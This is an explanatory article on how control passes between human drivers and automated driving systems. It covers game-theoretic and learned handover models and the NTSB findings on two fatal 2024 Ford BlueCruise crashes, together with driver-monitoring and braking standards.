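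Designers could avoid this by separately estimating the probability that the driver will try to take over and the probability that the attempt will succeed. A low value for each would call for a different remedy. An alert might help a driver who is unlikely to act, but it would not fix a slow or faulty interface.

Even a well-chosen *p* may change during a journey. *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models*, by Costen, Rigter and colleagues, addresses a related problem. Its framework also chooses who controls a robot at each step, but it treats the human's performance as uncertain because it depends on things the planner cannot observe, such as fatigue and skill. This seems closer to driving, where the software must estimate from indirect signs how well the driver would steer.

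The costs behind *D* are also uncertain. In *Demo*, a short account of their later work, Banik and Hovakimyan describe training neural networks to estimate these costs from data. They report that early results were better than leaving one party in control throughout.

### When the driver and the system disagree

Flip-Team assumes that the human and the system have identical interests. In a car, the two usually share the broad aim of arriving safely, but the model also requires them to put the same value on *D*.

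In the earlier example of the dazzled camera, the driver's *D* is 15 − 2 = 13, while the software's is 1 − 2 = −1 because it has not registered the glare. The driver has good reason to take over, but the system has no reason to request a handover, so the driver must rely on an override, however low *p* is. A driver can also make the opposite error, overestimating the chance of a rare accident and overriding a system that would have handled the situation.

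Flip Co-op includes a version for partners whose costs differ. It looks for a single table of numbers that captures how each party's costs change when that party alone changes its move. A game with such a table, known as a potential game, is much easier to solve than one with two separate sets of costs. But when the human is driving, the table exists only if both parties agree on *D*. They may disagree about how burdensome it is to switch, for example, but not about how much better one of them would drive. This version therefore doesn't cover the case of the dazzled camera either.

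### Someone always has control

Flip-Team makes handovers look safer than they are because it cannot represent a moment when the human and the system each leave the driving to the other. If both request a change while the system is driving, the model always gives the human control. In a real car, the system might stop steering before the driver has a proper grip on the wheel.

Even a small chance of this could change the best move. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of handovers leave the car without a driver, and that this costs 20 more than leaving the system in control. With *D* at 0.7 and switching costs of 0.55 in total, the relative cost of a handover is:

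0.55 − (0.99 × 0.7) + (0.01 × 20) = 0.057

The handover would have saved 0.15 without that risk, but the risk makes it slightly better for the team to leave the system in control, even though the human is the better driver.

Flip-Team also assumes that both parties know who has control. In FlipIt, players could not tell who held the resource until somebody moved. FlipIt's assumption fits a driver who wrongly believes the system is steering. Such a driver would see no need to request a change, and Flip-Team would treat the driver as idle and the car as under control.

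Flip-Team leaves out control conflicts for the same reason. If an override fails in the game, the human's attempt has no effect on the car's path. In a real car, a driver who turns the steering wheel against the system may move the car even without gaining control of it, and the car may follow a path that neither the driver intended nor the system planned.

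## A learned manager that chooses the driver

A manager is a third component, usually software, that monitors the driving and decides whether the human or the automated system has control. It could act as the common planner that Flip-Team assumes and real cars lack. Neither driver would then have to predict what the other will do.

A learned manager learns its rules for choosing the driver through training, whereas engineers could also write such rules by hand, for example that the human drives in snow. Designers usually train the manager by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different choices, receives a numerical reward or penalty for the results, and gradually favours the choices that turn out well.

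### Putting a price on control

Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, set out what such a manager should minimise. At each step, the manager takes account of the situation on the road and who drove last, then picks a driver. The cost of a journey is the sum over all its steps:

total cost = Σ [ *e*(*s*, *a*) + *c*(*d*) + *x*(*d*, *d*′) ]

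- *e*(*s*, *a*) is the environment cost of taking action *a* in situation *s*, such as steering too close to another car.
- *c*(*d*) is the cost of giving driver *d* control for one step. Designers can raise it for the human to limit the human's workload.
- *x*(*d*, *d*′) is the cost of switching from the previous driver, *d*′, to driver *d*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in heavy traffic the environment cost averages 3 per step when the system drives and 1 when the human drives. Human control adds 0.5 per step, and each switch adds 2. Human driving then lowers the total cost by 1.5 per step, but switching to the human and back adds 4, so the manager should switch only if the heavy traffic will last at least three steps. Unlike an override in Flip-Team, a switch ordered by the manager always succeeds.

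Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues call their model a two-layer decision process. In one layer, the manager picks a driver and the driver picks an action. In the other, the action affects conditions on the road, no matter who chose it. This lets the software learn each driver's habits separately from the behaviour of the traffic. A fleet of cars could therefore pool what it learns about traffic while keeping a separate model of each human.

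The test used a simulated grid with three lanes. Entering a square carried a penalty of 0 for clear road, 2 for grass, 4 for a stone and 10 for a car. The vehicle moved forward at every step, and whoever had control chose to go left, straight on or right. The automated driver had learned to drive on roads without other cars. The simulated human chose the square that seemed to have the lowest penalty but often misjudged the penalties. Over thousands of short drives, the manager learned to leave the automated driver in control when traffic was light and to give the human control when it was heavy. With ten teams that pooled their traffic data, the method made considerably less serious mistakes while learning than a general-purpose algorithm did. With a single team, the two performed about equally.

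This way of learning would be hard to use on a real road. Where the algorithm has little data about a driver or a situation, it assumes the most favourable possibility that the data allow. This optimism leads it to try unfamiliar options, and a bad choice in traffic could injure someone, whereas on a grid it only adds a few points to a score.

### Training the system for its share of the driving

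The system in the 2020 model had already learned to do all the driving. *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage* (Straitouri, Singla and colleagues, 2021) trained the system and the manager together. "Triage" means deciding whether the machine or the human handles each situation. If the human will always drive in snow, the system can specialise in other conditions. Training the two together is difficult because the best way to train the system depends on which situations it will get, and the best way to divide the situations depends on what the system can do.

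The method has two stages. The first uses recordings of the human driving alone, which allow some training without any risk on the road. In the second, the human and the system drive together, and the software adjusts the system's driving only on the steps where the system has control. This stage can also capture changes in the human's behaviour that the recordings could not show.

Straitouri and colleagues tried three scenarios on a similar grid, with drives of 20 steps and a simulated human who looked only one step ahead.

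| Scenario | Human's weakness | System's weakness | Cost of control per step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different blind spots | Ignores cars | Ignores grass | None | Team beat either driver alone; system drove about 45% of the time |
| Human wants to keep driving | Ignores cars | None | 1 for the system | Team beat either driver alone; system drove about 25% of the time |
| Switching distracts the human | Ignores grass, and cars at the moment of switching | Ignores stones | 1 for the human | Team beat a version whose system could not adapt |

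The last scenario is the most relevant to real drivers. In the version used for comparison, the system had already learned to do all the driving, and only the manager could still learn. In one drive, this manager switched to the human because the system would have ignored a stone ahead. The human was momentarily inattentive after the switch and ignored a car. With the full method, the system kept control at the same point because the training had accounted for the human's lapse.

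In the other two scenarios, the full method and the comparison version did about equally well, so training the system for its share of the driving made a clear difference only when switching changed how the human drove. The result is still valuable because Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues had assumed that people drive the same way after a switch, while acknowledging that this is often untrue. But in the last scenario, the second stage of training took 200,000 simulated drives, far more than a real driver could provide.

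### Choosing a driver by what each can detect

Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2023), in *Compensating for Sensing Failures via Delegation in Human-AI Hybrid Systems*, studied drivers that fail because they do not notice another car. The manager in their study receives one image representing what the human can detect and another representing what the system can detect, along with information such as the weather, the light and the distance to the destination. It can change the driver at every step, up to ten times a second.

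At the end of the drive, the manager gets 100 points for reaching the destination or −100 for failing. It then loses one point for every step and another for each time it switched to the other driver and immediately back.

The simulation was a two-dimensional map with a T-junction and a crossroads, where other cars did not give way. The simulated human and the automated system were both programs that followed the same rules for speed and braking and differed only in what they detected. Fog or darkness could hide a car from the human, while a blocked sensor could hide one from the system. In some runs the system could not recognise cars of a certain colour, to represent errors in image-recognition software.

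Fuchs and colleagues chose conditions in which they knew whether each driver would succeed alone. They called a collision avoidable if choosing a different driver would have prevented it. The trained manager had no avoidable collisions in any condition, while a manager that chose at random every one to four seconds had up to 26 in a single condition. The published average rewards imply that this was about half of the test drives, as expected from a random choice between a driver who will crash and one who will not.

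A random manager is therefore a weak baseline. A manager that already knew which driver could cope, and always chose that driver, would also have had no avoidable collisions. The experiment is good evidence that the manager learned to recognise a sound driver, but it does not test whether alternating between two drivers can outperform the better one driving alone. Fuchs and colleagues also report increases in average reward of up to 390%, but nearly all the rewards were negative, so the collision counts are easier to interpret.

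### Intervening only when something is wrong

*Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2024) describes a later version of the manager, which acts only when the car goes too fast or gets too close to another vehicle. The manager then observes the situation and chooses a driver, who keeps control until this happens again. It may choose the same driver again if the other would be no better.

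The manager does not observe what happens between interventions, or know what either driver is trying to optimise. It has to learn where each choice tends to lead. If *V*(*s*) is the value of being in situation *s*, the best choice of driver *d* satisfies:

*V*(*s*) = max over *d* of Σ *P*(*k* | *s*, *d*) × [*R* + *γV*(*k*)]

*P*(*k* | *s*, *d*) is the probability that, if *d* drives from situation *s*, the next intervention or the end of the drive will come in situation *k*. *R* is the reward, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later results. A driver who is fine now but likely to cause trouble at the next junction therefore has a lower value than one who will get through it.

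The reward for a whole drive is:

*R* = *G* − tanh(*δ* × Σ *f* × *c*)

*G* is 1 if the car reaches its destination and 0 if not. The sum covers the three kinds of breach, where *f* is how often each kind occurred and *c* is its weight (5 for speeding, 20 for getting too close and 75 for a collision). Tanh keeps the penalty between 0 and 1. The manager is thus penalised for letting the car reach a state that requires intervention, even if the car reaches its destination.

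The published scaling factor, *δ*, is 300, which seems to be a mistake in either the formula or the setting. At a speeding frequency of only 0.01, the expression inside tanh is 300 × 0.01 × 5 = 15, so the penalty is almost exactly 1, the same as for a collision. Dividing by 300 instead would give the graded penalties that Fuchs and colleagues describe. At a frequency of 1, the penalty would be about 0.02 for speeding, 0.07 for getting too close and 0.24 for a collision.

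### What the 187% measures

Fuchs and colleagues tested the 2024 manager at a simulated crossroads without traffic lights. The car had to turn left, turn right or go straight while avoiding two vehicles that did not give way to it. Both drivers were again programs, and they controlled only the car's speed.

In tests where one driver had no faults, the manager learned to rely on that driver and matched its success rate. The large gains came when both drivers had faults. The human was driving at night and always detected cars in the headlights. Outside the headlights, the human was less likely to notice a car the further away it was. The system could miss cars of a certain colour at any distance. A good manager could use the system for a car outside the headlights and the human for a car whose colour the system might miss.

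| Manoeuvre | Increase over the better solo driver | Increase over a random manager |
|---|---|---|
| Right turn | Over 54% | Over 110% |
| Left turn | Over 175% | 187% |

These figures compare success rates, the share of 250 test drives in which the car reached its destination in time and without a collision. In their abstract, Fuchs and colleagues say that the team performed at about 187% of the best solo driver's level. In their detailed results, however, they report 187% as the increase over the random manager on the left turn, and "over 175%" as the increase over the better solo driver.

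A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so if the manager raised it by 175% on left turns, the better solo driver must have succeeded on at most 36% of them. The same reasoning gives a maximum of 65% for right turns. The manager made a real difference, but both drivers crashed or ran out of time on most left turns when driving alone.

Waiting for a breach can also leave too little time to stop. The simulated drivers try to stay at least 10 metres from other vehicles, and the manager's limits are similar. At the top speed of 9.5 metres per second, with the simulated braking of 1.8 metres per second squared, the car needs 9.5² ÷ (2 × 1.8) = 25 metres to stop. If the manager switches drivers when a stationary car is 10 metres ahead, neither driver can stop in time. At the left-turn speed of 3.5 metres per second, the car needs 3.4 metres, so a change of driver could still help. A real human would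 also need time to resume driving, which the simulation does not include.

### From simulated drivers to people

Two of the researchers behind these managers also worked on *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026), which proposes a conceptual framework that combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. The symbols are meant to give people and software a shared vocabulary. Semi-autonomous driving is one of the paper's two illustrations. With a manager built this way, a driver might learn why control is changing, for example because fog has shortened the camera's range.

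Scaraggi and colleagues also cite a reason for caution, a review of 370 experimental results by Vaccaro and colleagues. It found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Losses were more likely in decision tasks than in creative ones, and more likely when the AI alone outperformed the human alone. The review was not specifically about driving, but a car with a very capable system and a less capable human seems to fit the pattern in which teams tend to do worse.

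The simulated teams mostly avoided such losses, perhaps because simulated humans take control the moment the manager assigns it and, except in the one triage scenario, drive just as well after a switch as before. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues, Straitouri and colleagues, and Fuchs and colleagues all left tests with real users or real-world systems to future work.

### Knowing when to defer

A manager helps only if it can predict which driver will do better from then on. If it uses probabilities, they should be calibrated, meaning that they match how often events happen. When a calibrated system estimates its chance of a serious error at 4%, it should make one in about 4% of those cases. An overconfident system makes errors more often than it predicts.

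Suppose, in an invented example, that a car is driving into thickening fog. The human has a 3% chance of a serious error in every ten-second stretch, and switching drivers carries no penalty. The automated system's risk doubles with each stretch, but the system estimates it at only a quarter of its true value.

| Ten-second stretch | System's true risk | System's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.25% |
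| 2 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 4% | 1% |
| 4 | 8% | 2% |
| 5 | 16% | 4% |

A calibrated system would defer to the human at the start of the third stretch, when its risk rises above 3%. The overconfident system defers at the start of the fifth, 20 seconds too late. During those 20 seconds, the chance of at least one serious error is 1 − (0.96 × 0.92), or 11.7%, compared with 5.9% if the human were driving.

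The manager also needs a good estimate of how safely the human would drive. If the driver has stopped paying attention and would have a 10% risk in each stretch, handing over at the third stretch would raise the risk over the next 20 seconds from 11.7% to 19%. The overconfident system would then defer at the right time, but only because its error happened to offset the driver's inattention.

Calibration alone is not enough either, because to choose well the manager has to distinguish the stretches where the system is safer from those where the human is. A system that reported a 6.2% risk in every stretch would be right on average over many such drives, since 6.2% is the mean of the five true figures. But it would hand over at the start, when it was still the better driver.

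In the 2024 simulations, the human sometimes did worse when it was slightly less dark. Fuchs and colleagues think that better visibility probably led the human to respond to the wrong car and miss the one that mattered. A manager that assumed people always drive better with more light would have misjudged these cases.

Some evidence suggests that a learned manager can tolerate imprecise information. In 2023, Fuchs and colleagues added random errors to the manager's information about fog and darkness, and it still had no avoidable collisions. But those errors were centred on the true values, so the test did not cover an overconfident system, which errs in the same direction every time.

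### Who checks the manager

In a simulation, researchers can run the same situation with each driver and see whether the manager chose correctly, but on a road they see only what happened with the driver the manager chose. If the automated system drives safely through fog, nobody learns whether the human would have had more trouble. If the human crashes just after a switch, the automated system might have crashed too. A manager could therefore make poor choices for a long time without leaving clear evidence.

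More learned software could monitor the manager, but someone would then have to check that software too. Fixed limits on speed and distance are easier to inspect, and the 2024 manager already uses them to decide when to intervene. But these limits work only if the measurements are accurate. If the system, the manager and the distance check all rely on the same camera and low sun overexposes its image, all three may miss the same car.

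### Whether a driver would accept the switches

In some conditions, the 2023 manager switched drivers so often that it would be exhausting to drive with. At the T-junction, when fog affected both the human and the system and the system was also prone to colour errors, it made an average of 31 ordinary switches and more than 16 immediate reversals in under 20 seconds. Either driver could have completed this drive alone, so none of the switches was necessary. At the crossroads in the same conditions, it made none. Fuchs and colleagues had penalised immediate reversals but not ordinary switches, and they suggest that future versions could penalise both. They also assumed that the human and the system were always ready to take control.

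The 2024 manager should be less intrusive because it acts only after a breach and loses reward for each breach. But a driver may still object to losing control. Straitouri and colleagues represent a wish to keep driving as a penalty of 1 point for each step of system control. On their grid, the penalty is 2 points for hitting a patch of grass and 10 for getting dangerously close to a car. A designer who sets the penalty for system control is deciding how much danger to accept so that the driver can keep driving, and two drivers might want very different settings.

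The human in these models cannot refuse a switch or fail to notice one, so the models, like Flip-Team, leave out control conflicts and moments when nobody is driving.

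## When neither party drives

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using hands-free partial automation drove into stationary vehicles at high speed, about a week apart, and three people died. The drivers were supposed to be watching the road, but neither they nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

The fullest public account of the crashes is *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB investigates serious transport accidents in the United States and can recommend changes but not order them.

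### How a reliable system can leave a hazard unanswered

A common explanation for such crashes has two premises and a conclusion:

1. When a system drives reliably, the person supervising it pays less attention.
2. The system cannot respond to every hazard, and it may not warn the driver when it reaches a limit.
3. A hazard beyond the system's limits may therefore get no response from anyone.

There is good evidence that drivers pay less attention when partial automation is on. The NTSB cites several studies of everyday driving in which people handled phones and screens more, and looked away from the road for longer, with it on than when driving manually. This may be partly because people switch the automation on in easy traffic, where they would look away more in any car. But Reagan and colleagues (2025) found much more of this behaviour with a later system, which could steer for longer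 without interruption, than with an earlier one from the same carmaker.

Hazards are also easier to miss when they are rare. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) briefly showed people road scenes in a laboratory. When 1% of the scenes contained a sudden, obvious hazard, people missed 57% of the hazards. A driver whose car handles nearly everything is in a similar position, because events that need a human response are rare.

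Above 65 mph (105 km/h), the adaptive cruise control in Ford's BlueCruise system does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this restriction because the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stationary car, and braking suddenly for no reason is dangerous. The owner's manual says that cruise control is not a collision avoidance system, but does not mention the restriction.

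The car also has a separate automatic emergency brake. According to the manual, the brake can respond to stationary vehicles at any speed, but may work less well at night. Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect current systems of this type to reach the confidence level needed to brake for a stationary vehicle in conditions like those of the two crashes.

The driver and the system tend to be weak in the same situations. On a nearly empty motorway at night, for example, cars travel so fast that the cruise control does not respond to a stationary vehicle, and drivers have little reason to expect one.

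### The automation conundrum

In 2017, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley wrote that the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its human overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when needed. She called this the automation conundrum.

This can cancel out the benefit of a better system, as some invented numbers show:

| | Earlier system | Improved system |
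|---|---|---|
| Hazards the system misses, out of 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Share of those that the driver also misses | 5% | 30% |
| Hazards that get no response | 50 | 60 |

The improved system misses 80% fewer hazards, but the driver is six times as likely to miss the ones that remain. If the driver had missed only 20% of those, the number of unanswered hazards would have fallen to 40. Engineers therefore cannot tell whether a car has become safer from the system's failures alone, though the conundrum does not prove that better automation causes more crashes.

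In a 2014 review of studies of automated driving, De Winter, Happee and colleagues found that drivers could be more aware of their surroundings with automation on than when driving manually, if they were motivated or instructed to look for things on the road. When they did other tasks instead, their awareness was worse than in manual driving. Automation seems to free some of drivers' attention, and their awareness depends on how they use it. Outside experiments, few drivers have anyone to remind them to watch the road.

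Drivers who are watching the road may still fail to act. Victor and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a very reliable system on a test track, then put a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Although the drivers knew that the system had limits, 21 of 76 crashed while looking straight at the obstacle. Many had apparently expected the car to deal with it. This is the clearest form of mutual deferral, because the drivers saw the obstacle but left the response to a system that was not going to act.

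### San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, where the limit was 70 mph. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. The road was straight and had street lights, and the Honda would have been in view for the last 1,300 feet (about 400 metres), or 12 seconds at that speed. Another driver had already changed lanes to avoid it.

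The Ford's driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. A camera on the steering column monitored where he was looking. If a driver looks away from the road for five straight seconds, BlueCruise gives an alert. If he doesn't look back, the alerts become more urgent, and eventually the car slows to a crawl or stops.

The driver received two alerts with both a sound and a message, one 29 seconds before the crash and the other 8 seconds before. For the last five seconds, the NTSB has a detailed record of his gaze:

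| Where he looked | For how long |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

He spent one second of the five looking at the road. But a 0.2-second glance was enough to restart the five-second count, so the software classified him as attentive throughout and gave no further alert.

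The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, counting the final four seconds and five to eight seconds before each alert. But he must have looked away 34 to 37 seconds before the crash to trigger the first alert, so most of that interval falls outside the last 30 seconds. The records support a minimum of about 10 to 13 seconds of the last 30, which is still a long time to look away at that speed.

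The second alert came early enough for him to stop. The Honda was then about 270 metres away. A driver who took two seconds to react and then braked at 7 metres per second squared would have needed less than 150 metres.

The Honda's driver died. The Ford's driver, who had minor injuries, told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." The Ford's emergency braking system was switched on but never requested braking. The module that should have recorded what the sensors detected saved nothing about the crash, so nobody can tell whether the system failed to detect the Honda or detected it and did not request braking.

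### Philadelphia

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, another Mach-E was travelling through roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia at 72.4 mph (117 km/h), where the speed limit was 45 mph (72 km/h). According to the police, a Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A car ahead of the Mach-E swerved around the stopped cars. The Mach-E hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing in the road, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of his car.

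Twenty-six seconds before the crash, the Ford's driver, a 23-year-old woman, received an alert for looking away. The monitoring software recorded her gaze as on the road throughout the last five seconds and classified her as attentive, with high confidence. But the camera also took one photograph, two seconds before impact. It shows her facing forward with her eyes open and her left hand holding a dark object that looks like a phone near the top of the steering wheel.

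Investigators recreated her position in another Mach-E. When their test driver looked at a phone held there, the software recorded him as looking through the windscreen. Her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, but investigators could not examine the phone to find out whether she was using an app. The NTSB therefore treats phone use as likely but not certain.

This car did record what its sensors detected. Two seconds before impact, they were probably still tracking the car that had swerved away. They registered the Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale where emergency braking requires a 5. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to react.

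### Distraction, intoxication and reliance

Alcohol played a different role in each crash. In San Antonio, the intoxicated driver was the man in the stationary Honda. His blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes a driver is intoxicated, which may be why he had stopped in the road. A police officer checked the Ford's driver at the scene and found no signs of intoxication, though Texas does not automatically require toxicology tests after a fatal crash.

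The NTSB estimates that the Ford's driver in Philadelphia had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre when she crashed; the legal limit is 0.08. A blood test also found signs of cannabis use. A driver in that condition might have hit the Elantra in any car, so the crash is weak evidence of how automation alone affects attention.

The San Antonio crash is stronger evidence, but the NTSB still had to infer that the driver relied too much on the system. Investigators did not get to interview him, and people also look at navigation screens when they drive manually. The NTSB based its conclusion on his long looks away, the two alerts and signs that he understood BlueCruise. The inference seems reasonable, because a driver who was steering manually and looked away for at least five seconds, twice within half a minute, would probably have drifted out of the lane. The drift might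 then have brought his attention back to the road.

There is no sign that either driver knew braking was necessary, so neither clearly deferred to the car over it. The San Antonio driver does seem to have relied on the car to watch the road, though that was his job under partial automation. While the car stayed in its lane and kept its speed, he could not tell from its behaviour that nobody was watching for stationary vehicles.

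### The findings and Ford's reply

On 31 March 2026, the NTSB determined that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was that the driver relied too much on the automation, became distracted and failed to respond. The car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed. The NTSB attributed the Philadelphia crash to the driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and to distraction caused by overreliance on the automation and misuse of it. Speeding contributed, as did Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limiting feature properly with BlueCruise.

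Ford stressed that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", Skores reports in *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. In a statement carried by ArcaMax, Ford spokesperson Amy Mast also called alcohol impairment a key factor, which fits the Philadelphia driver much better than the San Antonio driver. According to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*, Ford has said throughout that BlueCruise is not a crash avoidance system and does not replace the driver's attention.

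Ford's reply is consistent with the findings, because a system with no defects can still drive into a stationary car if its designers expected the human to deal with such cars. The dispute is about whether a system should depend on the human's attention when its design tends to reduce that attention.

Marketing can make this worse. At the hearing, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy showed a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct an orchestra with her eyes closed, according to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO. Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026) reports that the federal vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is also investigating BlueCruise and upgraded its investigation in January 2025.

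### Earlier crashes

The pattern is older than BlueCruise. In 2016, a driver in Williston, Florida, died in a crash while using Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation. The car checked his engagement by measuring the force of his hands on the steering wheel, and it detected them for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on. In a later Tesla crash, in Mountain View, California, the driver was playing a game on his phone.

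The 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows more plainly how engineers can build deferral into software. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The software was supposed to do all the driving and an Uber employee was supposed to supervise from the driver's seat. The NTSB found that the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian.

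When the software finally calculated that a collision was imminent, it suppressed hard braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added this delay to prevent violent reactions to false alarms, and they relied on the employee to intervene. But the software did not alert her during that second, and she had been looking at her phone. Uber also disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

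### What crash rates show

Two crashes cannot show whether partial automation makes driving more dangerous overall, since it may also prevent crashes that nobody hears about. Cicchino (2024) studied its effect on crash rates for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. She compared Nissan and BMW vehicles that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash avoidance features. After adjusting for factors such as headlight quality, she did not find a lower crash rate in the vehicles with partial automation.

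Her comparison covered Nissans from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017, so it may not apply to the newest systems. But it suggests that any benefit from steadier steering and following distances was small, or that drivers' reduced attention offset it. Automatic emergency braking has a better record. The NTSB cites research showing that, together with collision warnings, it reduces crashes and makes the remaining ones less severe.

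Official crash reports are of little help in comparing manufacturers, because the numbers depend on how companies find out about crashes as well as how often crashes happen. Since July 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes that happen within 30 seconds of partial automation being in use. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, while Ford had reported 35. But most of Tesla's reports came from data that its cars transmit automatically. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when investigators called.

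### Watching the driver

Better eye tracking could close some of the gaps in BlueCruise. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has stricter criteria for its top ratings:

| | BlueCruise in the two crashes | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks | Not counted together | Alert after 10 seconds in total within 30 seconds |
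| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

In San Antonio, the first sign of each alert would have come two seconds earlier under the three-second limit, and none of the driver's final glances would have reset the count. In Philadelphia, the car might have detected the phone. The NTSB has asked Ford to make such changes in new vehicles and NHTSA to require them of all manufacturers. Ford says it will seriously consider the recommendations.

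A perfect eye tracker would not have prevented the crashes of the test-track drivers who looked straight at the obstacle. An alert also cannot guarantee more than a brief look. The San Antonio driver received an alert eight seconds before the crash, but three seconds later he was mostly looking at the screen again. Drivers may also get used to frequent alerts. Mueller and colleagues (2025) found that drivers using a system that required hands on the wheel received a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles (5 km) on average.

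Another approach is to give the driver something to do. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) found that drivers stayed more engaged when the system yielded easily to their steering, even though it kept less precisely to the middle of the lane. Drivers notice the small deviations and keep helping to steer. But this works only if their hands are on the wheel, and hands-free driving is the main attraction of BlueCruise.

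### Locking the driver out

A car can also block automation in unsuitable conditions. Ford restricts hands-free driving to certain mapped motorways, which the NTSB considers a useful safeguard. But roadworks alone do not disable the feature, so it remained available in Philadelphia.

UN Regulation 171, which took effect in 2024, requires partial automation systems to monitor whether the driver is engaged, give increasingly urgent warnings if not, and stop the car if the driver does not respond. It also provides for locking drivers out of the system until they restart the car if they repeatedly fail to stay engaged. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations and has no equivalent standard.

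A lockout penalises drivers for looking away, so it may encourage them to watch the road, but its timing matters. If a car had switched off its automation at the second alert in San Antonio, it would have returned the steering to a distracted driver at 75 mph. It would be safer for the car to keep driving until the driver is clearly attentive again, and only then switch the automation off for the rest of the trip.

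Distraction lockouts may not stop a drunk driver who keeps looking ahead. The NTSB wants all new cars to detect alcohol impairment and prevent or limit driving. Congress told the Department of Transportation to finalise a rule on such technology by November 2024, but the department missed the deadline.

### Slowing the car down

Speed limits for automation help even when the driver is not paying attention. If the approaching vehicle had been travelling at 45 mph instead of 71 mph, the Elantra would have been in view for about 8 seconds instead of 5. The cruise control's restriction on stationary vehicles would not have applied, and the emergency brake would have been more likely to help.

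Ford's cars can already adjust their cruising speed to the posted limit, but BlueCruise does not require drivers to use this feature. Drivers can set it to allow up to 20 mph above the limit, which would still have permitted 65 mph in the Philadelphia roadworks. The NTSB wants Ford to choose tolerances that take account of the road and what the system can handle.

A new federal standard will require stronger emergency braking on most new cars from September 2029. The cars must be able to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph (100 km/h), including at night. Between 62 and about 90 mph, the brakes must activate, but the standard sets no minimum reduction in speed.

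The NTSB calculates that if a car travelling at 74 mph began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would hit a stationary vehicle at about 39 mph. In one set of American crash data, the chance of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph. BlueCruise allows hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, a speed at which the new standard does not guarantee that the car can stop in time.

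## Handing control back to a human who has been deferring

Under conditional automation, the driver may be reading or watching a film when the system issues a transition demand.

### The stages of a handover

Suppose a car is travelling at 33 metres per second (119 km/h) on a motorway while the driver reads from a tablet. The system cannot handle the roadworks ahead.

| Stage | What should happen | What can go wrong |
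|---|---|---|
| Detection | The system recognises that it cannot drive through the roadworks | It misses the limit, or recognises it too late |
| Transition demand | The car alerts the driver with a light, a sound or a vibration | The driver misses the alert or mistakes it for a different one |
| Looking up | The driver puts the tablet down and looks at the road | The driver finishes the paragraph first |
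| Understanding | The driver sees which lane is closed and checks the mirrors | The driver sees the cones but not the car in the next lane |
| Acting | The driver takes the wheel and brakes or steers | The driver brakes or swerves too hard |
| Confirmation | The system stops driving, and the driver knows that it has | One of them is wrong about who is driving |

A failure of detection is the hardest to recover from, because without a demand the driver has no reason to look up.

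The stages overlap in practice, since a driver can reach for the wheel while still working out what is happening. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which moving the arms back to the controls took longer than noticing the demand and thinking about it. The driver with the tablet may therefore know what to do before their hands are back on the controls.

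### Mode error

Mode confusion is a false belief about which party or function is active. A mode error is an action, or a failure to act, caused by that belief. *What driver-related obstacles are involved in self-driving cars?*, a fact sheet from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, makes this distinction. A driver who brakes too late because they wrongly believe that adaptive cruise control is on has made a mode error.

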